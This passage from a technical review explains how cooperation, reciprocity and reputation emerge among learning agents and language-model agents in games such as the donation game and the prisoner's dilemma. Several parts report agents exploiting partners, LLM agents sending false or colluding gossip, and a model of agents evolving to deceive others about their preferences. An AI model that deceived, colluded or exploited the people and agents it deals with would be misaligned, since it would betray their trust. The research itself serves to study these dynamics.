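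The formula assumes that the partner is learning to maximise its own return and that it chooses actions more often the more valuable they are to it. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update can be written in a similar form, so LOLA was already doing a less direct version of the same thing. In 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, their agents consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, they cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding up the extra term over all of an agent's partners.

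Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term vanishes at any equilibrium. They present this as an advantage because the method won't disturb a stable arrangement. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term alone can't move two agents out of it once they have settled there.

The method also requires an estimate of the partner's advantage. The published algorithm computes this estimate from the partner's rewards, so it assumes that the agent already knows what its partner wants.

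*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes **Reciprocators**, agents with an added reward for returning favours and harms. Each agent keeps a running balance of how much its partner's actions have raised or lowered its expected return, minus how much its own actions have raised or lowered the partner's. In each step, the agent's bonus is this balance multiplied by the effect of its action on the partner's expected return. Suppose the balance is 1.5, and giving would raise the partner's expected return by 1.5. Giving then earns a bonus of 2.25, which is more than the 1 the agent loses by giving. If the balance is −1.5, the bonus for giving is −2.25, and hurting the partner earns a positive bonus.

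The balance works much like the chips in the favour-trading models, except that a Reciprocator also earns a bonus for harming a partner who is in debt to it. The bonus gives it a reason to get even, but not necessarily a reason to care how its partner fares.

Zhou and colleagues paired several kinds of learner with a naive one in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the average payoffs, on a scale where mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1. M-FOS, an earlier method, learns to influence a partner by going through the partner's training many times.

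| Agent's learning method | Agent's payoff | Naive partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **LOLA** | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| **M-FOS** | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| **Reciprocator** | 0.97 | 0.94 |

M-FOS earns the most for itself and leaves its partner with almost nothing. The Reciprocator is the only one of the four that teaches a naive partner to cooperate and then shares the gains almost equally. It was also competitive against more sophisticated methods, earning 0.94 to M-FOS's 1.02 when the two played each other. In the Coin Game, two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies.

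In games where the Reciprocator learned from sampled play, its rate of cooperation with a naive partner rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the balance measuring favours against what the partner would usually do. Once the partner cooperates reliably, its cooperation is no longer better than usual and stops adding to the balance. The bonus then shrinks, ordinary reward outweighs it, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner defects more in response, so its moves affect the balance again and the cycle repeats. A designer also has to set the bonus's weight by hand, and each agent must be able to see the others' rewards.

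**Reciprocal Q-augmentation** (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, 2026) does not use the partner's rewards. The agent learns a Q-function, which estimates the long-run value to itself of each combination of moves, and learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move. It estimates a move's value to the partner by applying its own Q-function with the roles swapped, then adds that estimate, weighted by α, to the move's value to itself. In a single round of the donation game, it behaves exactly like an agent that puts weight α on its partner's payoff, so it gives if α is above one third.

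An agent trained only in this way is easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues used payoffs 1 point a round higher than the running example's. With that point subtracted, the cooperative agent averaged −0.3 against a naive learner, which averaged 2.7. They therefore trained a hostile policy alongside the cooperative one, by subtracting the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of what a cooperative partner would have delivered. When the total passes a limit, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps and then returns to cooperating.

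With this switch, the pair earned a combined 3.99 of a possible 4 points a round, while two copies of the naive learner had earned 0. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or was still learning alongside its partner.

Swapping roles works only if the partner would want what the agent would want in its place. An agent that likes chocolate, for example, would buy it for a friend who prefers vanilla. Morri and colleagues say that the agent and its partner need the same available moves and the same basic payoff structure, though the method did cope with partners whose payoffs differed in size.

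The threat of punishment also helped less when the difficulty was coordination. In CleanUp-lite, the switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps while training against a naive learner. The purely cooperative version attempted half as many and achieved a slightly higher joint reward, though the results varied considerably between runs.

### When learned cooperation is stable

None of these experiments shows which cooperative policies will last once agents have found them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* for agents that use Q-learning, a naive method that estimates the value of each move and usually picks the best, but tries a random one with probability ε. They proved that a set of policies is stable under Q-learning if, in every situation, each agent's prescribed move earns it strictly more in the long run than the alternative.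 The same test applies to actor-critic methods such as A2C.

The table gives some of the resulting conditions. Play in these models never ends, even where partners change, so the learning algorithm's discount factor γ serves as δ.

| What carries the response | Policy | Stable if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner's memory of the last round** | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ above 1/3 |
| **The partner's memory of the last round** | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ above 1/2 |
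| **A reputation that others see with probability q** | Cooperate only with partners in good standing | γq > c/b | q above 0.37 at γ = 0.9 |
| **An environment in which defection lowers the benefit from b to b′** | Always cooperate | γ > c/(b − b′) | γ above 1/2 if b′ = 1 |

The thresholds for grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift match those that game theory gives for perfectly rational players, so naive learners can sustain cooperation under the same conditions if they reach it. Learners don't keep playing tit-for-tat, however. If the partner plays it and γ is above c/b, an agent does better by always cooperating, so it learns to retaliate less.

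Despite its low threshold, grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is large and ε is small. Win-stay, lose-shift can recover from an accidental defection, and the simulated agents learned it reliably. Designers therefore have a reason to make the benefit comfortably larger than twice the cost. In the game that Foerster, Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues used, b is exactly 2c, so win-stay, lose-shift would need γ to exceed 1, which is impossible, and cooperation has to rest on other rules.

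Constant defection also passes the test at every value of γ. Geng and colleagues' agents still sometimes escaped from defection, because they learned from finite samples of play, and chance variation in those samples occasionally shifted their strategies enough for them to start cooperating. Smaller batches make this variation larger. In a simpler game, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round, the rate of escape fell exponentially as batch size grew. Enlarging the batch to make training smoother may therefore make it harder for agents to leave defection.

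The analysis also found that Q-learners can settle into mostly cooperating without any reciprocity, in the *one-shot* donation game, where defecting always earns more. This can happen if they start with optimistic estimates and ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.42 in the running example. They cooperate only because they explore too little to correct their estimates. Most training uses far less exploration than that, so anyone who sees agents cooperate should check whether they still do so when no partner can respond.

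When Geng and colleagues let agents choose among whole strategies instead of single moves, the population moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat, much as evolving populations do. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and a rule that does the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout these cycles.

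### How small the test games are

Most of these results come from two agents with two moves each. In the mathematical versions, a policy consists of five probabilities, and Weis and colleagues' recurrent network had 128 hidden units. CleanUp-lite, one of the richer settings, uses a four-by-five grid. A few tests are larger. Duque and colleagues report strong results in Commons Harvest, a game in which a group can over-pick a shared stock of apples, and Geng and colleagues simulated networks of agents.

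Methods that learn to cooperate in small games don't always do so in more complex settings. M-FOS reached cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when policies were short tables and payoffs could be calculated exactly. But when Meulemans and colleagues applied its learning rule to a recurrent network that learned from sampled games, the whole group defected. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might be well suited to learning cooperation in a mixed pool, because they already adapt in context and have trained on very varied behaviour, but their experiments did not include a language model.

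The agents in these games also hardly ever have to discover what their partners want, and this simplification matters more for preference fulfilment. In the Coin Game, for example, the partner always wants the coins of its own colour. The nearest exception is a bargaining game that Duque and colleagues adapted, in which each agent's values for the items change from round to round. These values are private in the original game, but they made them public because their algorithm would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over the standard learners they compared it with.

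## Designing who meets whom and what they know

Besides changing how agents learn, as in the previous section, a designer can change the society they learn in by deciding whether partners stay together, whether they may leave, what they can find out about each other and which other agents are in the pool. Most of these choices affect the incentive to serve others by changing how much the help an agent receives later depends on what it does now.

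### Changing partners and freedom to leave

Fixed pairs create the strongest incentive, because the partner can respond in every later round. Drawing partners from a pool weakens it, and a large enough pool removes it.

Freedom to leave can protect cooperators. In the running example, a cooperator that leaves a defector loses 1 once instead of every round. But leaving also benefits defectors if new partners are available at once, know nothing of an agent's past and always begin by cooperating. An agent that defects and leaves every round then earns 3 a round, while one that stays and cooperates earns 2, so no value of δ makes serving a partner worthwhile here.

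A short delay is enough to restore the incentive. If an agent has to spend one round alone after a pairing breaks up, defecting and leaving earns 3 only every second round. Staying is then better if δ is at least c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the running example. At δ = 0.9, staying is worth 20 and repeatedly defecting and leaving is worth 15.8. (Here δ measures only impatience, because pairings last until someone leaves.)

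### Reputation

The other remedy is to let new partners know how an agent has behaved. This allows indirect reciprocity, where agents treat a partner according to how it is known to have treated others.

Suppose agents never meet the same partner twice, and each has a chance q of knowing its partner's record. They help everyone except partners they know to be defectors. An agent that always helps earns b − c a round. An agent that never helps still receives b from partners that don't know its record, so it averages (1 − q)b. Helping is better if b − c is greater than (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

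q > c/b.

In the running example, partners have to know an agent's record more than a third of the time. With discounting, the condition is δq > c/b, which matches the condition Geng and colleagues found for Q-learners.

The condition doesn't depend on the size of the pool. In a randomly matched pool of 100 agents, an agent's future dealings with any one partner are worth only about 0.18 at δ = 0.9, far less than the cost of helping that partner. But if partners can see the agent's record half the time, helping is worthwhile in a pool of any size. The designer can set q directly by choosing how often agents see a partner's record before they act.

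### What should count against an agent

The simplest kind of record is an image score, which counts help in an agent's favour and refusals against it, whoever the recipient was. An agent that punishes a defector by refusing to help therefore damages its own record. Suppose every agent sees its partner's last move, and an agent meets a known defector. Refusing to help saves the agent 1, but its next partner will see the refusal and withhold a benefit of 3, which is worth 2.7 now, so the agent does better to help the defector. If all agents do this, defectors lose nothing by defecting, and nobody has a reason to help.

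Raising q or δ doesn't solve the problem. An agent loses more than it saves by refusing whenever δqb is greater than c, which is also the condition under which a good reputation is worth having.

A second-order norm solves it by also considering the recipient's reputation. The table compares image scoring with a strict norm of this kind.

| What the donor does | Donor's new reputation under image scoring | Under a strict second-order norm |
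|---|---|---|
| **Helps a partner with a good reputation** | Good | Good |
| **Refuses a partner with a good reputation** | Bad | Bad |
| **Helps a partner with a bad reputation** | Good | Bad |
| **Refuses a partner with a bad reputation** | Bad | Good |

Under the strict norm, an agent that refuses to help a defector saves 1 and keeps its good reputation, so punishing is in its interest. A defector can regain a good reputation by helping someone who has one. Milder norms don't penalise agents for helping a defector. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms, now known as the "leading eight", that can maintain cooperation.

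### When agents disagree about reputations

Second-order norms work only if agents largely agree about who has a good reputation, because a mistake about one agent can lead to disagreements about others. Suppose agent A refuses to help B because it believes B is a defector. An onlooker that thinks well of B will lower its opinion of A. If that onlooker later refuses to help A, agents that still think well of A will lower their opinion of the onlooker.

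We can work out how far this goes. Suppose all agents watch every encounter and apply the strict norm privately, and each judgement has a chance e of being wrong. Let d be the chance that two onlookers disagree about a given agent. If they disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about the donor, whether it helps or refuses, unless exactly one of them makes a mistake. If they agree about the recipient, they will disagree about the donor only if exactly one of them makes a mistake. After each new judgement, the chance of disagreement is therefore

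d + 2e(1 − e)(1 − 2d),

which keeps rising until d reaches 1/2. With a 1% error rate, onlookers who start in complete agreement disagree about a quarter of the agents after judging each of them 17 times. In the end they agree no more often than if they had tossed coins. Helping and refusing are then equally likely to earn an agent a good reputation, so it has no reason to help.

Under image scoring, errors don't accumulate like this, because an onlooker's opinion of a donor doesn't depend on its opinion of the recipient. Two onlookers would disagree about only 2% of agents. A designer who wants the benefits of a second-order norm therefore needs a way to keep opinions aligned, such as a single public record or a channel for agents to compare judgements.

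### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested such a channel in its donation game with nine language-model agents, each instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff. No pair met more than once, so nobody could repay a favour directly. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip condition, the recipient then sent a message to the whole group in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. All agents could read the accumulated messages before acting.

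The discount factor of 0.99 exceeded the threshold for cooperation, c/b = 0.2, so gossip could support cooperation as an equilibrium. Constant defection was also an equilibrium, and without gossip it was the only one. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no known end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 0% | 100% |
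| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0% | 69% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 0% | 94% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

The paper classifies the first four as reasoning models and the others as chat models. Results varied widely between runs (standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points) for the three models that cooperated least when there was gossip.

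When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as theory predicts for self-interested players. Some of the chat models still cooperated often without the incentive to do so, so their high cooperation rates in the table are weaker evidence that they were responding to it.

The agents also withheld help from an agent that always defected and never gossiped, and reasoning models criticised it in 92.2% of encounters. Some messages in the main experiment were false, including praise for defectors, but most groups still cooperated at high rates. The later version of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a test with agents that collude in their gossip and reports that the other agents still identified persistent defectors and gradually excluded them.

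Cooperation also depended on what the messages could contain. It fell sharply for most models when the recipient could send only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning. An agreed meaning helped, but several models still cooperated less than they did with open-ended gossip.

The prompts helped the agents by explaining two standard methods for finding equilibria. Without these explanations, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated fully, but LLaMA 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2 cooperated less. All agents also read the same messages, which probably kept their opinions of one another fairly similar. Gossip that passes privately from one agent to another might not work as well.

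### Letting agents choose their partners

If agents can choose their partners, a good reputation also brings more partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi tested this in *Partner selection for the emergence of cooperation in multi-agent systems using reinforcement learning* (2020). Their agents saw each candidate's last move, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators could choose one another. Defectors also chose partners that had just cooperated, but these partners often retaliated, and the defectors learned to cooperate.

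*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) describes four phases of learning in that experiment. Mutual cooperation rose at first, then gave way to exploitation of the cooperators, and then to mutual defection as more agents stopped tolerating exploitation. Finally, mutual cooperation returned.

Son and colleagues varied what such agents know about each other. They trained 32 Q-learning agents in a game whose benefit was five times its cost. Each agent had one network for choosing partners and another for playing. Both networks received the other agent's last one, five or ten moves, and in half of the settings they also received a number identifying that agent. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

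Without identity numbers, the final level of mutual cooperation didn't differ significantly with the length of the record. But cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to reach its peak with the longer records, while it spread within the first 50,000 when the record held only one move. Defectors can use a longer record to find victims, because an agent that retaliates has some refusals on its record and one that always cooperates has almost none. Defectors learned to choose the agents that always cooperate. As with image scoring, the record listed an agent's refusals but not whom it had refused.

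When agents saw only one past move, adding identity numbers reduced mutual cooperation, which ended below 30%. With five or ten past moves it ended above 50%, and the difference from the runs without identity numbers was no longer clear. Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each agent has to learn. Few agents choose a defector, so a defector only has to learn to exploit the one partner it chooses, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its many visitors separately.

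This doesn't mean designers should hide identities in general, since direct reciprocity depends on recognising partners. The playing networks had no memory of their own past dealings with a partner, so they could link an identity number to how that partner behaved only through slow changes to their weights.

### Networks

In many environments, agents can meet only their neighbours on a map or network. Son and colleagues also studied this case, with 32 agents that met random neighbours and saw only each neighbour's last move. They generated 100 networks of each of three standard types and trained the agents for 100,000 rounds on every network.

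When agents were linked at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 20%, which gives each agent about six neighbours on average. Son and colleagues argue that having more neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because an agent is less likely to meet the same kind of strategy twice in a row and so learns less from any one partner's retaliation.

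Mutual defection also depended on the average path length, meaning the average number of links it takes to get from one agent to another. This effect could be isolated in "small-world" networks, where some links were rewired at random but the average number of neighbours stayed at four. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, but exceeded 90% in some networks where it was shorter than 3. A likely reason is that defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so it reaches everyone sooner when paths are short.

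Sparse networks also help cooperation in models where individuals copy successful neighbours, but for a different reason. Cooperators in clusters mostly meet one another, so they can earn more than nearby defectors. In a large network where everyone has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k. The running example would need a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, to meet this condition. The rule doesn't carry over to Son and colleagues' learners. Their small-world networks satisfied it on average, with b/c = 5 and four neighbours, but many runs still ended in defection.

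Language-model agents may not benefit from network structure in the same way either. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* that fixed networks did not stabilize cooperation among the models they tested.

### Adding agents with fixed rules

A designer can also add agents whose behaviour never changes. If these agents always cooperate, they give the others no reason to do the same.

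Hintze and Adami demonstrated this with simulations of a public goods game in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024). Five players each decide whether to put a dollar into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all five. A player who contributes gets back r/5 dollars from its own contribution, so contributing loses the player money if r is below 5, but the group gains if r is above 1.

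Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players, each defined by its probability of contributing, over 10,000 generations. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to pass on their probability to the next generation. In each game, AI agents replaced a share ρ of the player's four neighbours under one of three policies.

- *Agents always contribute.* The players became no more likely to contribute. Total contributions rose only because the agents themselves contributed.
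- *Each player controls the agents around it.* Players evolved to make their agents contribute while they kept their own dollar.
- *Agents mirror the player.* Each agent contributed with the same probability as the player. This made the players contribute at much lower values of r.

Mirroring works because a player that contributes a dollar also causes an average of 4ρ agents to contribute. Its own dollar returns r/5, and so does each of theirs, so contributing is worthwhile if

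r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

The threshold is 5 without agents, 1.67 when agents replace half of the neighbours, and 1 when they replace all of them. In the donation game, a partner that mirrors the agent's move with probability ρ, and otherwise defects, makes giving worthwhile if ρ is greater than c/b. The same threshold applies to reputation, because in both cases the probability is how often the response depends on what the agent did.

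The agents mirrored players unrealistically well, because they knew each player's probability exactly and responded within the same round, so players didn't have to wait for a return. The model also ignored what the agents gave up by contributing. Hintze and Adami's players were evolving probabilities and no people took part, although *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), an article for the university, claims in its subtitle that the agents "override natural human greed".

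A network can have too many reciprocating agents added to it. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) placed bots at random among individuals who copy successful neighbours. Some bots reciprocated both cooperation and defection. Others were neutral, neither giving nor taking anything. The table applies their formulas to the running example and shows the smallest share of bots at which individuals cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

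| Neighbours per individual | Reciprocating bots | Neutral bots |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 11% | 33% |
| **6** | 20% | 60% |
| **8** | 24% | 71% |

Even neutral bots help, because each individual then deals with fewer ordinary individuals. If each individual has four neighbours, cooperation peaks when about 45% of the network are reciprocating bots or about 60% are neutral bots. Above these shares, the bots keep cooperators from forming clusters and leave defectors with fewer cooperative neighbours to copy.

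The formulas assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom individuals copy. The upper limit may not apply to reinforcement learning, since an agent that learns from its own reward doesn't need to copy a neighbour. The lower limit is more relevant to a designer, although it too comes from a model of imitation. Both studies suggest that a designer who adds fixed agents to a pool should choose ones that reciprocate.

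### Randomising what agents want

Agents can also differ in what they want. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents whose rewards sometimes included other agents' payoffs, without telling them exactly how much those payoffs counted. The method, RUSP, changes the agents' rewards and observations during training but not the rules of the game.

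At the start of each training episode, the environment divides the agents into random groups. For each agent, it draws a random weight for every group member's payoff, including the agent's own, and scales these weights to add up to 1. The agent's reward is the weighted sum of the group's payoffs. In a group of two, for example, an agent's reward might be 60% of its own payoff plus 40% of its partner's. In the running example, giving would then change its reward by −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6, so it would gain by giving even in a single round. This holds whenever the weight on its own payoff is below 75%. A group may also have only one agent, whose reward is then its own payoff.

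Each agent gets its own noisy readings of the true weights and knows how unreliable those readings are. The amount of noise varies separately for each agent and relationship, so one agent in a pair may know that they share rewards while the other has little idea.

An agent that doesn't know whether it shares rewards with its partner does well to respond in kind, because cooperation suggests that they share rewards and defection suggests that they don't. Even a partner that cares only about its own payoff then has a reason to cooperate. Kreps and colleagues had found that doubt about a partner's payoffs can have a similar effect on rational players.

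#### Direct reciprocity and the role of past versions

Baker first tested the method in a repeated donation game with c = 2 and b = 4, in which each training round had a 10% chance of being the last. The two agents shared rewards in half of the episodes. In about three quarters of those, a given agent's weights made giving worthwhile even if the partner never responded. In the final test, Baker rewarded each agent only with its own payoff and told it this without noise.

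Agents trained without the method always defected, while those trained with it cooperated with one another and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity emerged sooner when the maximum noise was higher. It never emerged when teammates always shared rewards equally and everyone knew who was on which team.

The noise also had to differ between agents. When both agents received the same noisy readings, they ended up always defecting. When they received different readings with the same amount of noise, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a constant defector too.

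During training, each agent also had a 10% chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen earlier version of the policy. Baker found that this made reciprocity much more stable, probably because the older versions kept the agents' partners varied.

#### Reputation and teams

To study indirect reciprocity, Baker used three agents. In each round, two played while the third watched. In one test, a trained agent watched another agent play and met it only in the last round. The other agent either always cooperated or always defected, and the trained agent defected much more often against the defector. Agents trained without the method, or with the method but no noise, failed this test.

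A harder test required a trained agent to track two reputations. It first played a few rounds with another trained agent, which then played against an agent that always defected. The first agent then met both of them. Ideally it would refuse the defector but cooperate with its old partner, even if that partner had also refused the defector. In some runs it cooperated up to 60% more with the old partner than with the defector, but play was far from perfect. It learned to tell them apart only if training had included both noise and a high share of past versions.

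Baker also looked at whether agents would form teams in a game called Prisoner's Buddy. Each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, while the agent it chose gains 1. An agent may therefore be tempted to leave its partner for someone new. Agents trained only on their own payoffs never formed teams and earned nothing. Those trained with the method formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode.

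In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents compete for food that can support only two. They can attack each other, and an agent that dies must wait to return. With enough noise during training, the same agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had teamed up to keep it from the food. The teammates fulfilled each other's preferences at the third agent's expense. These teams did worse than agents that Baker had assigned to fixed teams, and learning was slow, as 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes.

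The noise made no important difference in two apple-picking games, Cleanup and Harvest. Randomly shared rewards were enough to produce about as much cooperation as earlier methods had. Helping takes a long series of actions in both games, so the result suggests that noise isn't always necessary, though Baker didn't test whether the agents reciprocated.

In a later version of the paper, Baker added that reputations emerged much more reliably when some agents' rewards rose as others' payoffs fell, but gave no figures. More recent work has produced reciprocity without sharing rewards. Weis and colleagues made agents uncertain about their partners' strategies instead of their preferences, and the language models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tracked reputations without any training in the game.

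## From serving preferences to valuing them

Baker's agents sometimes gained from each other's payoffs because he wrote those gains into their training rewards. Without such rewards, selection or training will make agents care about others only if caring brings an advantage that selfish reciprocity doesn't. Economists have looked for such an advantage since the 1980s, mostly to explain altruism in people.

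### How selection can act on preferences

In the evolutionary models covered so far, individuals inherit or copy a rule for playing the game. In 1992 Güth and Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which individuals inherit preferences instead. Each individual does whatever best satisfies its preferences, and its material payoff, such as money or offspring, then determines how far those preferences spread. An individual may want its partner to do well or badly, but selection depends only on the individual's own material payoff.

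Individuals who want only material payoff do not necessarily end up with the most of it, because how others treat an individual may depend on what they think that individual wants. Robert Frank built a model on this idea in 1987, in which a conscience commits people to behaving honestly. A person with a conscience passes up some chances to cheat, but is also a safer partner. If others can recognise such people, even imperfectly, what they gain as trusted partners can make up for what they lose by not cheating.

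Some kinds of concern for others do not benefit the agent that has them in this way. In a single round of the donation game, an agent that puts a weight above one third on its partner's payoff gives to everyone. A selfish partner that knows this still does best by keeping its own 1 and accepting the 3.

A conditional preference does better. Suppose some agents get an extra 2 from enjoying mutual cooperation. They then value it at 4, more than the 3 they could get by exploiting a cooperator, but they still prefer to defect against a defector. If everyone can see everyone's preferences, two such agents can cooperate and earn a material payoff of 2 each, while selfish agents earn 0 with everybody. The preference spreads, although the enjoyment itself adds nothing to material payoffs.

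### A game in which caring pays

Simple altruism can also spread if one agent's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, concluded that the success of altruism depends on how the two agents' actions interact. In their game, each agent chooses an amount of effort. If the agent chooses x and its partner chooses y, the agent's material payoff is

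x(ky + m − x),

where k measures how much the partner's effort helps and m is a positive constant. Take k = 0.5 and m = 12. A selfish agent does best to choose 6 + y/4, so two selfish agents settle on an effort of 8 and earn 64 each. They would earn 72 each if both chose 12, but then either could gain by doing less.

Now suppose an agent puts a weight of α on its partner's payoff. Because its effort helps its partner, it chooses an effort of 6 + (1 + α)y/4. Two agents with α = 1/3 each settle on an effort of 9 and earn 67.5. The table shows the agent's material payoff for three values of α when the agents know each other's preferences.

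| Agent's weight on its partner's payoff | Partner's weight is 0 | Partner's weight is 1/3 | Partner's weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 64.0 | 66.9 | 73.5 |
| **1/3** | 64.3 | 67.5 | 74.9 |
| **1** | 61.7 | 64.8 | 72.0 |

An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1/3 earns the most against each of the three partners. It can therefore spread in a selfish population, and selfish agents can't spread in a population of such agents. Agents that value their partner's payoff as much as their own earn the most when paired with each other, but a less generous newcomer to their population earns even more.

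Moderate altruism succeeds because a partner that knows the agent will work harder finds its own effort more worthwhile and works harder too, which helps the agent. A partner with α = 1/3 adds a third of a unit of effort for each extra unit it expects from the agent. An agent that puts a weight of 1/3 on the partner's payoff chooses the same effort as it would if it took this response into account.

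In general, the stable weight is k/(2 − k). *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* credits Possajennikov with proving this for both positive and negative k. If k is negative, each agent's effort harms the other and the stable weight is also negative, so the same process that produces care in one environment can produce malice in this one. At k = −1, for example, selection favours agents that put a weight of −1/3 on their partner's payoff. Two such agents earn 13.5 each, while two selfish agents would earn 16 each.

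### Hidden and faked preferences

The advantage of altruism disappears if partners can't see it. An altruist with α = 1/3 among selfish agents then earns 63.6, because its partners keep their effort at 8, while selfish agents earn 64 with each other. A selfish agent among hidden altruists earns 68.1, while the altruists earn 67.5. Selfishness therefore spreads whether the population starts out mostly selfish or mostly altruistic.

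In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) analysed two-player games in general, with preferences either visible or hidden. If players can't see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the material game, which in a single round of the donation game means mutual defection. If they can see them, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it gives the pair the highest possible joint payoff. In the donation game, that outcome is mutual cooperation.

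This second result suggests that Bester and Güth's altruists would be vulnerable to newcomers, because they earn 67.5 each when 72 is possible. Newcomers could copy the altruists' behaviour when paired with them but put in an effort of 12 with one another. They would then earn 67.5 with altruists and 72 among themselves. Economists call this a secret handshake. Bester and Güth's model rules it out by allowing only preferences that put a fixed weight on the partner's payoff.

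*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds agents that commit to a fixed action whatever their partner wants. In the example, an agent that always chooses 9 earns 67.5 against the altruists, the same as they earn with each other, so selection doesn't remove it. Playing a fixed action is also simpler than predicting what a partner will do. If selection penalises complexity, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play that game's selfish equilibrium, here an effort of 8.

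But the comparison changes when agents play many games. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, while an agent with a utility function can use the same function in all of them. With a large enough penalty on game-specific instructions, the simulated populations again evolved to care about others when the games rewarded it. The secret handshake also became less of a threat because it requires a more complicated strategy. Neural networks often train on many tasks at once and may face a similar pressure towards general rules. However, these simulations model evolution and assume that agents know each other's preferences.

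Agents can also pretend to care. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them. In their model, individuals can give up some payoff for greater cognitive sophistication, which gives them some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated partner. When the deception works, the deceiver knows what the partner wants and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When it fails, each sees the other's true preferences.

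Under mild conditions, an efficient outcome is stable only if a player gains less by departing from it than the effective cost of deception, which is the payoff a player gives up for extra sophistication divided by the chance that it fools a naive partner. In the running example, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If extra sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and fools a naive partner half the time, the effective cost is 0.6, so cooperation isn't stable. If it works only a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation can be stable.

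Some commitments can't be faked but still don't protect the agents that make them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who each choose an AI to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also defect, and each player sees which kind the other uses. Some of these people are conditional cooperators, but their preferences are private, so without a moral AI they may fail to recognise one another and defect.

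A moral AI solves this problem, because a selfish person can't use one and still defect. But selfish people with unconstrained AIs can exploit people who use the moral AI. The selfish people then earn more on average, so conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody chooses the moral AI. If people can refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AIs, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI and this decline stops. In other equilibria, selfish people still do better.

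### Meeting and choosing similar partners

Caring can spread even when preferences are hidden if individuals tend to meet others like themselves. Relatives, neighbours and members of the same religion often share values because they got them from the same source. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) use an index of assortativity to measure the tendency to meet similar others. When a preference is new and rare, the index is the chance that someone who has it meets a partner who has it too.

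They found that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and a particular kind of morality. The moral part asks what the individual would earn if both players did what it is about to do. If d is the weight on this part, the individual maximises

(1 − d) × its actual payoff + d × its payoff if both acted as it does.

The stable value of d equals the index of assortativity. In the donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, cooperating changes this total by 3d − 1, so the individual cooperates if d is above 1/3. This threshold is c/b, the same as for repetition and reputation. Here d is the chance that a newcomer's partner will act the same way as the newcomer because the two are alike, rather than because the partner has seen how the newcomer behaved.

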